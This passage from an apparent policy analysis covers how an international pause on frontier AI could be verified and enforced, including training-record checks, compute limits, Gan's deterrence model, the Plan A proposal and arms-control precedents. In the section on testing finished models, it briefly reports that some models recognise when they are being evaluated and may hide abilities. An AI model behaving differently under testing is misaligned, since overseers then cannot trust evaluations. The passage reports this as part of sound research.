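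5. The cluster repeats the training from the first copy and compares the result with the second. Small differences are normal, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on different chips. A larger difference means that the record has failed.
6. The cluster runs further tests for invented records. For example, a model should remember the data it has just seen especially well, and its performance should improve in the usual way as training continues.
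7. Only a short result leaves the room, such as "pass" or "fail".

Inspectors would combine this with the check on chip-hours, since confirming one run does not show that the developer carried out no others.

If a share *f* of the intervals between copies is false, inspectors who test *k* intervals at random have a 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k* chance of testing at least one false one. With 5% false, testing 60 intervals gives a 95% chance. With only one in 1,000 false, the same 60 tests give a chance of about 6%. Random checks are much better at exposing a largely invented record than at exposing a small alteration. This is one reason Baker and colleagues consider only work that takes thousands of chips several months.

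The check also takes fairly little compute. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for five months, roughly the scale of Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and saves 10,000 copies during training. Repeating 60 of the intervals between copies would take 0.6% of the original compute, or 600 chips for five months. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $18 million.

Researchers have since worked on individual steps. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a way to check fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, a few layers and a few steps at a time. A sealed area of a processor loads the relevant weights and confirms their hashes. It then recalculates the output, and the check fails if

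|recalculated output − recorded output| / |recorded output|

exceeds an agreed tolerance. The processor goes on to check how the training changed the weights.

That method requires both sides to trust the processor, which may be impossible if it comes from one of the two rivals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this requirement by recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster.

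None of this is ready for a treaty. Baker and colleagues say that researchers have done only limited testing of the defences against invented records, and that someone could find a new way to get past them. The random order in the first step also does not work for training in which a model generates new data as it learns, which is now common. Other tests might cover that kind of training.

### Testing the finished model

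A model's weights take up little space and are easy to copy, so inspectors can't count them as they count chips. They can test the model instead, and sealed hardware could let them do so without seeing the weights or revealing their test questions to the developer. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

These tests would suit an agreement that requires safety evaluations before release. They could also help enforce a halt, because a sudden improvement would suggest that someone had used more compute, better data or new methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes this but warns that test results can only justify further investigation. Researchers cannot yet predict how good a model should be from what went into it, and some models recognise when someone is testing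 them. Although a test can show that a model is able to do something, a model that fails may still be able to do it.

### Restrictions on research

Since a limit on compute alone would not stop progress, the MIRI draft restricts research too. Scher, one of its authors, lists 28 ways to check whether researchers comply:

| Aim | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Find secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants |
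| Monitor declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, approval of research plans |
| Check the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code and data, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
| Stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading | 3 | Better security, limits on AI that can do AI research |

Five of the 28 measures, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. Scher ranks the measures by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks.

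Many ways to inspect AI development have precedents in other industries. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects thanks to their information, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher thinks governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews, intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees without much difficulty. Most ways to check what chips are doing need substantial research first.

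Small experiments are among the hardest things for inspectors to detect. Scher cites Peter Barnett's study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent. The MIRI draft would let anyone own twice that many without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster this small in the world.

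Secret small-scale research is less damaging than it looks, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales. Researchers would need bigger clusters to find out which ones work, and bigger clusters are easier to detect. Inspectors could also review the code for every large training run and look for new methods, so anyone who used a secret discovery on a monitored cluster would expose it.

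Secret data centres would avoid that review, and Scher considers them the most difficult problem. They will become more dangerous as AI takes over more of the research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch and question, but copies of an AI system need only chips to run, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware. However, people would probably object less to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers.

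Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level, mainly because most people and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It seems less relevant to a government that secretly orders its own researchers to continue.

### Use inside companies

Inspectors who examined only public products would miss what developers do with unreleased models. This gap is serious because a developer may spend months using an unreleased model to build the next one.

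Developers already use automated filters to look for forbidden uses of their models. According to Scher, they could extend these filters to AI research fairly easily, but would find it much harder to prove to outsiders that the filters covered every use. He favours automated review of prompts and code, with human inspectors seeing only what it flags. This would protect more secrets than letting people read everything, but the reviewing system might make mistakes, and someone might manipulate it.

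AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for simpler methods. Inspectors would work alongside and question company staff, examine equipment by hand, and use AI agents to read company records. The article suggests that an unapproved training run would be hard to hide from them, just as it would be hard to take off without an air-traffic controller noticing.

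Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a small, carefully chosen group is harder to penetrate, and automation could reduce the number of people needed.

### Time and money

How soon inspections could begin depends on what an agreement requires. *AI Frontiers* makes a good case that a slowdown need not wait for perfect technology, at least if it restricts only the largest training runs at known sites. A run that uses 100,000 chips for several months would be hard to hide from people inside the building. The tools for checking a limit on research, or for confirming how a model was trained without revealing the developer's secrets, are much less mature.

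Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" of verification, meaning sets of methods that could each address all four questions.

| Layer | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Much stronger protection against tampering, and perhaps new chips |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | New equipment and software to interpret the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Field tests, trusted clusters and possibly millions of sensors |
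| Whistleblower programmes | Legal protection and safe ways to report |
| Interviews with staff | Access to employees and agreed questions |
| National intelligence | Agencies that can already do the work |

The last three could start with little preparation, although nobody knows how reliable they would be. Some of the first three need years of work. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in current chips are strong enough, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Recording devices and sensors would avoid much of that expense because technicians could add some of them to existing equipment. However, a device between two servers might have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so it could save only a sample of the data.

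Other assessments also suggest that hardware methods are immature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists some as still needing research and development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that testing and installing verification tools takes substantial time. Governments that wait for an AI catastrophe before funding this work may not have enough time to complete it.

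Baker and colleagues recommend developing and piloting the systems, then having leading security experts try to break them, before manufacturing them in large numbers. Spending has been tiny compared with the possible cost. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of hardware designs, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for similar work in 2025.

### Hidden sites and scattered chips

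A government might cheat by not declaring a data centre, but Baker and colleagues argue that it would still have to obtain chips, equipment and staff, and that each could expose the project even if satellites missed the building. Tracking chips from the factory would make a large secret site much harder to supply.

The Soviet biological weapons programme gives some reason to doubt that insiders will reveal violations, since its huge staff kept its scale secret for years. Witnesses are useful only if they can speak safely, which is why Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An authoritarian government could still make speaking too risky for most of them.

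Developers are also learning to spread training across many smaller sites. This weakens inspections that look for large buildings, but it affects chip tracking less, and developers still need staff. The MIRI draft's low limit on unmonitored chips would help, and Scher suggests that the agreement could restrict research into decentralised training. These measures work best while training still needs thousands of specialised chips, but the amount of compute needed for a given ability is falling.

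### Trade secrets and military computers

Inspections meant to reassure a rival can also reveal secrets to it, and AI companies' secrets are unusually valuable. Stealing a model's weights, for example, could give a rival the result of an entire training run. The trusted cluster is promising because so little information leaves it. The sensors and recording devices could themselves be used for spying, so Baker and colleagues suggest simple, public designs that both sides examine, with random samples taken apart to check for hidden functions.

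Secrets are harder to protect when inspectors examine research. An auditor who reads code or attends meetings may remember an important idea, and some of the most valuable methods can be described in a few sentences. AI auditors could help because inspectors could erase their memory afterwards, but they are not yet reliable enough. Scher also warns that governments could misuse their power to monitor researchers, using it for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

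If an agreement exempted military data centres, a government could train forbidden models there, but if inspectors could enter, they might learn what the armed forces use AI for or where an adversary could attack them. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so sharing locations may be acceptable. The system could also exclude work that uses few chips, which would spare many specialised military models but make a rule limiting military AI itself difficult to check.

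Governments may be even more reluctant to accept hardware that enforces the rules. Some proposals would have chips stop working properly without regular approval, or let a large training run start only after every party authorises it. A rival could use such a system to disable military or civilian computers during a crisis. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk. Baker and colleagues also describe a version in which inspectors can see every approval but cannot refuse any.

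## How fast progress shortens the time to respond

An AI agreement would begin with limits and tests suited to the models of the day. As AI improved, a limit set in FLOP would allow more capable models each year, and the tests would stop showing how capable the best models were. A member that cheated would also need less time to overtake the others.

### Compute limits that drift

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in later years to match a model that takes that much today.

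| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), citing a 2024 study, puts the yearly gain at two to six times. It also says the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a company whose largest run is a twenty-fifth of the limit would reach it in two years. Inspectors would then have more companies to watch, and each company could do more without reaching the limit.

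The MIRI draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100 chips has the same problem. Today those chips would need about five years to reach the draft's ceiling for a training run. After two years of threefold annual gains, they could match a model trained at today's ceiling in about 200 days, or in about 50 days if the annual gains were sixfold.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary partly because good data is scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found yearly gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but it calls this method quite unreliable. Converting short intervals into yearly rates can also produce absurd results. If a model matched one released a month earlier with a fifth of the compute, the implied yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million.

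Algorithmic efficiency may also have no single rate of improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) discusses an earlier estimate that efficiency improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. It found that for models trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the ten-year gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period. At the much larger scale of 2023 models, 72% of the gain (measured on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

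If that is right, a limit could stay accurate for several years and then quickly go out of date when someone finds another such improvement. Someone with a few hidden chips may also be able to do less than gains measured at the frontier suggest.

Governments could lower the limit on a schedule. The limit would have to fall by two-thirds every year to match threefold annual gains. If the true gain were sixfold, the limit would be four times too high after two years. The EU's law lets the European Commission change the threshold, which is easier than amending a treaty that needs every member's consent. But each reduction would cover smaller data centres, so inspectors would have to monitor many more of them.

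### Tests that fall behind

A limit on models' abilities would not drift in this way, but it would require measuring those abilities. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

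*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a stricter version of the horizon, requiring success 80% of the time, was doubling about every four months. If METR's main measure grows as fast and new tasks take a year to prepare, those tasks will need to measure horizons eight times as long as today's. A 16-hour horizon would become 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Longer tasks also take longer to test on people, so the tests become slower and more expensive to build even though they are needed sooner.

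Other tests have gone out of date within months. The best model scored about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, when the set appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, and the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model that scored 62.7% also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which used features designed by OpenAI. A treaty that limited scores on such a test would have to specify the software too, because otherwise a developer could stay under the limit by submitting its model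 with the weaker software.

Models can also behave differently if they recognise a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one real interaction, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

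### What deterrence requires

The speed of progress also affects how much inspection it takes to stop a member from cheating. Gan calculates the amount needed in the two-country game, where a successful breakout is worth 3.2, mutual restraint 2.5 and a mutual race 1.0.

Suppose one country keeps the pause and the other secretly advances. Inspectors find violations at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The first country has a response window of *w* months. If inspectors find the violation within that time, the country restarts its own programme and the violator gets only 1.0. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−*mw*), so a country does at least as well by complying if

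3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

Subtracting 1.0 from both sides and rearranging gives e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5 / 2.2, and taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ ξ / *w*, where ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383.

The number ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with restraint. Halving the response window doubles the amount of inspection needed.

Each country also has to be willing to pay. In the example, inspection costs each of them 27*m*, and restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement can hold only if

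ξ / *w* ≤ 0.056,

which means that the response window must be at least 6.9 months.

With a 12-month window, the required detection rate is 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would have about a 32% chance of finding a violation within the window, and would take 31 months on average to find one. The 32% chance is enough to deter a country that weighs its gains and losses as assumed in the game.

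This level of inspection gives much less protection against a government that cheats anyway, because the cheating would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that rate to 10% would take six times as much inspection and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from restraint. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on inspection, they would have only a 49% chance of finding the violation in time.

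### The shrinking window

The response window depends on how quickly the follower can overtake a leader that has stopped. Gan assumes the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. During the pause, neither side's models improve but compute doubles every six months, so a follower that waits before cheating starts from the same position with more chips.

| Month of the pause when cheating starts | Months needed to overtake | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Gain from restraint after that cost |
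|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Inspectors need the same 32% chance of success throughout, but they have less and less time. The time available falls to the minimum of 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough inspection to deter cheating costs more than restraint is worth, and both countries would rather race. Fixed rules can therefore fail partway through a pause. A system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

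The cost of inspection makes a large difference, as does any delay between finding a violation and restarting development. This table gives the last month in which Gan's agreement can hold:

| Cost of inspection | No delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| As in the example | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double | Never | Never | Never |

Gan's pause lasts 36 months. With cheap inspection and no delay, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when a violator no longer has time to overtake before the scheduled restart. At the original cost, each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Faster growth in compute also shortens it. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9.

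The time to respond also depends on how the follower keeps up. Gan's follower gets 81% of its initial progress from drafting, which fades as it catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need for drafting would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. With that follower, an agreement could not begin at the original inspection cost, but it could at half that cost. On these assumptions, China's efforts to make its own chips would leave the United States less time to respond, even if Chinese models stayed just as far behind.

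Members could gain time by better protecting the leader's methods. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds about three months to the initial catch-up time. Members could also commit to equal amounts of safety research and include it in the inspections. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this lowers the risk of catastrophe by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. As an illustration, Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk assumed in the game. This makes restraint more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5.

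### How much weight the date can bear

Month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. Gan assumed the payoffs and the cost of inspection, and inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. The study is a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing, then checked the results.

The date also depends heavily on the assumed danger. The game's risks are milder than in the scenario Gan uses for the rest of the model, where development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. With those higher risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because at first a government would rather wait than restart such a dangerous race. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, restraint is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

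Gan also counts a temporary lead as decisive. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing until the pause ends, the follower overtakes the paused leader. But the leader restarts at month 36 and is still the first to build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, at month 39.6. If it matters most who reaches that point first, the follower gains no decisive advantage by cheating. The calculation applies if a few months of superiority would be decisive, for example because a government could use them to disable its rival's weapons.

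The leader could cheat too. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but that window may also shrink as compute grows. If it does, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

The downward trend in response time is more convincing than any of these dates. In every version where the countries have some time to respond, they have less after two years. Response time shrinks because compute grows, so a pause that stopped this growth would also stop the shrinking. The "hardwired" pause would go further, because phasing out training chips would reduce the compute available for a breakout.

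### The five-year pause in Plan A

Gan proposes this test for Plan A, the scenario in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

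A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the longest pause Gan's main example can support. Extending Gan's equations to the last weeks of a five-year pause gives a catch-up time of a little over a month. Inspection would have to cost less than a fifth as much as it does in the example for the agreement to last the full five years.

Verification might be cheap. 80,000 Hours' summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, says verification would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a data centre. Gan's example doesn't use dollars, so the figures can't be compared directly, but in it inspection uses up more than half the gain from restraint on the first day.

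A cheating country could also hide less under Plan A than in Gan's example, where the follower can secretly run its entire programme. Plan A would move almost all AI chips into data centres that both countries audit, so a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

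*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, is less reassuring. It estimates that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and it puts the chance that some secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20%. Both figures are judgements more than measurements. *Additional research for Plan A* gives a median estimate of the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips for a secret project, before allowing for detection, with very large uncertainty. The median is close to Epoch AI's high estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China through 2025.

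Better methods could make up for a shortage of chips. If its efficiency tripled every year, a project with 0.5% of the world's compute could do within five years what would take all of the world's compute today. With sixfold yearly gains, it would need three years. The planners want progress to come mainly from more chips and would slow the search for better methods, because a secret project could obtain leaked methods but not guarded chips.

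But the plan also requires developers to publish their training code and methods, so that rivals and outside researchers can check one another's work. This openness would help a member that cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights* gives a guess of 38% for the share of all progress that a secret project could then use. Its guess falls to 24% if only selected auditors see the methods and report what matters for safety, and to 7% under strict secrecy.

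The same author considers an open breakdown more likely than a successful secret project. He or she cites a colleague's estimate of about a 50% chance of breakdown in the first ten years, or about 7% a year if the risk is constant. Relying on more chips makes a breakdown more dangerous, because both countries would resume racing with far more compute than before, a surplus the author calls "dry tinder".

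Plan A's remedy is to build new data centres where the rival can reach them. American chips added after the agreement would go to Mongolia, next to China, and Chinese ones to Canada. If the agreement failed, each country would destroy its own chips there before the other could seize them, and fall back on smaller reserves that preserved the earlier balance of power. Destroying chips could take much less time than catching up with a rival, so this might work even if there were very little time to respond. But both governments would have to put their most valuable computers within reach of an adversary, which may be harder to negotiate than the pause itself.

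### What critics want to restrict

Much of the criticism of Plan A concerns more efficient methods of building AI. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that researchers would probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the publication of such research. Defenders answered that the plan already includes significant efforts to slow this research, and that restricting publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

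Another participant pointed out that once such a method existed, keeping it secret would not preserve the agreement, because Washington and Beijing would both know the method and either could use it without the other finding out.

A sudden discovery of this kind may be unlikely. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that dramatic improvements have rarely worked with far less compute than frontier models use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* partly supports this, since it found much smaller gains at small scales. But a few rare changes produced most of the progress at large scales, so a decade without one would not show that the next was far away.

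A different proposal from the same discussion would restrict the supply of chips and let research on methods continue. Its supporter thinks this alone could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years in many cases. The restriction would leave less compute for a breakout and less "dry tinder" if the agreement collapsed. But methods would keep improving, so governments would have to keep lowering their limits and looking for smaller secret projects.

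Buteau notes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that a treaty based on compute stops being effective if small clusters become sufficient to train dangerous models. Astral Codex Ten accepts that this will eventually happen. Once a university's computers can train a dangerous model, no agreement can work between rivals that expect each other to cheat, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines. The writer therefore wants the two countries to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two. However, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), the AI 2040 plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers still can't make AI reliably do what people intend.

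A longer pause might require much more intrusive monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the complaint that Plan A would create a "global panopticon". That defence is persuasive while inspectors only have to track specialised chips in large data centres, but it would be much weaker if they had to search universities and small businesses. The same writer's introduction to the plan concedes that stopping all progress in chips and methods could take measures that seem authoritarian.

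## What follows a detected violation

Inspectors can report a violation, but the other members have to decide what to do about it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought arms control debates neglected this step. In January 1961 he asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "After detection—what?" He answered that a government may cheat even if it expects others to find out, as long as it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" their reaction (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

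Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, discussed four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He also thought restoration was a weak deterrent, because the violator gains if nobody reacts and may be no worse off than without the agreement if others do. He therefore wanted injured countries to be ready to go further, although this would mean spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race.

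Stronger enforcement can also make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must settle the terms before they can enforce them. When they expect a long relationship, a violator has more future cooperation to lose, but each side also has more reason to hold out for better terms. Suppose a government that holds out for a year loses 3 units of benefit but wins terms worth 1 extra unit a year. Holding out is worthwhile if the agreement will last 20 years, but not if it will last two.

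Members can respond to a violation in five main ways:

| Response | How soon it can start | Cost to those who respond | When a violator would take it seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Days | Low, though it may reveal how spies found out | If it cares about its reputation and others believe the evidence |
| Loss of benefits | Days to months | Moderate | If it still needs the benefits |
| Sanctions | Weeks to years | Moderate, and harder to bear over time | If no major power protects it |
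| Matching the violation | Weeks if prepared, otherwise years | High, since it usually ends the agreement | If the others would rather race than wait |
| Force | Hours to days if prepared | Possibly catastrophic | If it cannot hit back hard |

Publicly exposing a violation is the easiest response, but its effect depends on who presents the evidence. In the 1980s many American allies did not believe Washington's claims that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that governments may prefer to argue about evidence because accepting it would put pressure on them to act. Governments are also slow to act when a violation threatens somebody else. Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

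### Four cases

The time from finding to response has ranged from a day to more than 13 years.

| Case | Finding | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian missile | July 2014: Washington publicly accuses Russia | August 2019: the United States leaves the INF Treaty | 5 years |
| North Korea | April 1993: the IAEA finds a breach | October 2006: broad UN sanctions | 13½ years |
| Syria, first case | 21 August 2013: sarin attack near Damascus | 14 September 2013: plan to remove the weapons | 24 days |
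| Syria, second case | 4 April 2017: sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun | 7 April 2017: American missile strike | 3 days |
| Iran, enrichment | July 2019: Iran exceeds the agreed limits | September 2025: UN sanctions return | 6 years |
| Iran, inspections | 12 June 2025: the IAEA finds a breach | 13 June 2025: Israeli strikes | 1 day |

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States concluded that a new Russian cruise missile violated the treaty and raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013. Russia denied the violation and had begun deploying the missile by 2017. NATO formally endorsed the American finding only in December 2018. The United States had hesitated to leave the treaty partly because doing so would free Russia to build such missiles openly. It tested its own missile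 16 days after leaving, having started the research in 2017. The withdrawal left both countries free to build the missiles, but Russia kept the ones it had deployed in violation of the treaty.

In 1992, inspectors' samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The Clinton administration considered bombing the country's main nuclear site, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two reactors. According to Roberts, the chief American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, said sanctions were instrumental in this decision.

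North Korea's nuclear freeze lasted eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and in January 2003 North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the UN Security Council the next month, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. It adopted broad sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, too late to keep the country from developing a nuclear weapon.

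Syria shows how much a credible threat of force can achieve. In August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it belonged to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia then helped negotiate a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals by June 2014.

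Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons, however. After another sarin attack in 2017, President Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian air base with 59 cruise missiles. A year later the Syrian government attacked the town of Douma with chlorine, according to OPCW investigators, and American, British and French forces struck Syria within a week. Removing the declared stock reduced Syria's ability to carry out chemical attacks. The strikes punished individual attacks but did not reliably prevent later ones.

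In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was staying within the main limits. Iran waited a year and then exceeded them in small, announced steps. This resembles what Fearon calls renegotiation, in which a state threatens to stop cooperating unless it gets better terms. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

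Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's finding, though it had been preparing for months and would probably have attacked anyway. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The strikes did heavy damage and set back the programme, but Iran then suspended cooperation with inspectors, which made the programme much harder to observe. By the end of the year, the IAEA could not say where the enriched uranium was.

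These are famous failures, and members settle many smaller breaches quietly, so the cases probably make enforcement look worse than it usually is. But they resemble a major AI breach more than the smaller breaches do, because the violators wanted something they considered vital.

### Vetoes and powerful violators

Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions. Russia repeatedly used its veto to protect Syria, and in November 2017 it ended the work of the UN investigators who identified those responsible for chemical attacks. In 2024, another Russian veto ended the work of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, from which Russia was buying ammunition. Even without a veto, coalitions that agree on sanctions often weaken because companies evade the sanctions and governments lose interest.

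The 2015 Iran agreement included a way around the UN Security Council veto, known as "snapback". Any participant could report a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China declared this invalid, which limits the effect because each government carries out the sanctions itself.

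An AI agreement could use the same rule for chip exports or market access, making the penalty automatic unless members voted to waive it. This would help against a middle-sized violator that needs foreign technology, but less against the United States or China, which both have vetoes and nuclear weapons and control supplies that other countries need. When the United States abandoned the Iran agreement, the other participants objected but could not punish it. European governments failed to protect their own companies from renewed American sanctions, and most of the large companies left Iran.

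If either AI leader broke an agreement, effective punishment would have to come mainly from the other.

### When restarting is a credible reply

The most obvious punishment is to end the pause and restart development. Gan shows when a government would prefer this to waiting while its rival advances. With the numbers of the two-country game, restarting pays if

(1 − *p*₂) × *s* × *Z* > (*c* − *d*) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) × *Y*.

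The left side is the strategic value the country recovers by restarting. *Z* is the value of strategic control (4), *s* is the share the country would win in a race (0.5), and *p*₂ is the chance of catastrophe if both advance (0.4). The recovered value is (1 − *p*₂) × *s* × *Z* = 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2.

The right side is the added cost and risk of restarting. Development costs 0.8 (*c*) and pausing costs 0.2 (*d*), a difference of 0.6. A second racer also raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% (*p*₁) to 40%, which lowers the expected value of survival (*Y* = 1) by 0.2. The total is 0.8, which is less than the 1.2 on the left side, so the threat is credible.

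The result changes if governments think a race is more dangerous. The next table extends Gan's numbers by raising only the risk of a race between two countries.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race | Gain from mutual restraint | Value recovered by restarting | Added cost and danger | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Restart |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | Restart |
| 60% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Wait |
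| 80% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Wait |

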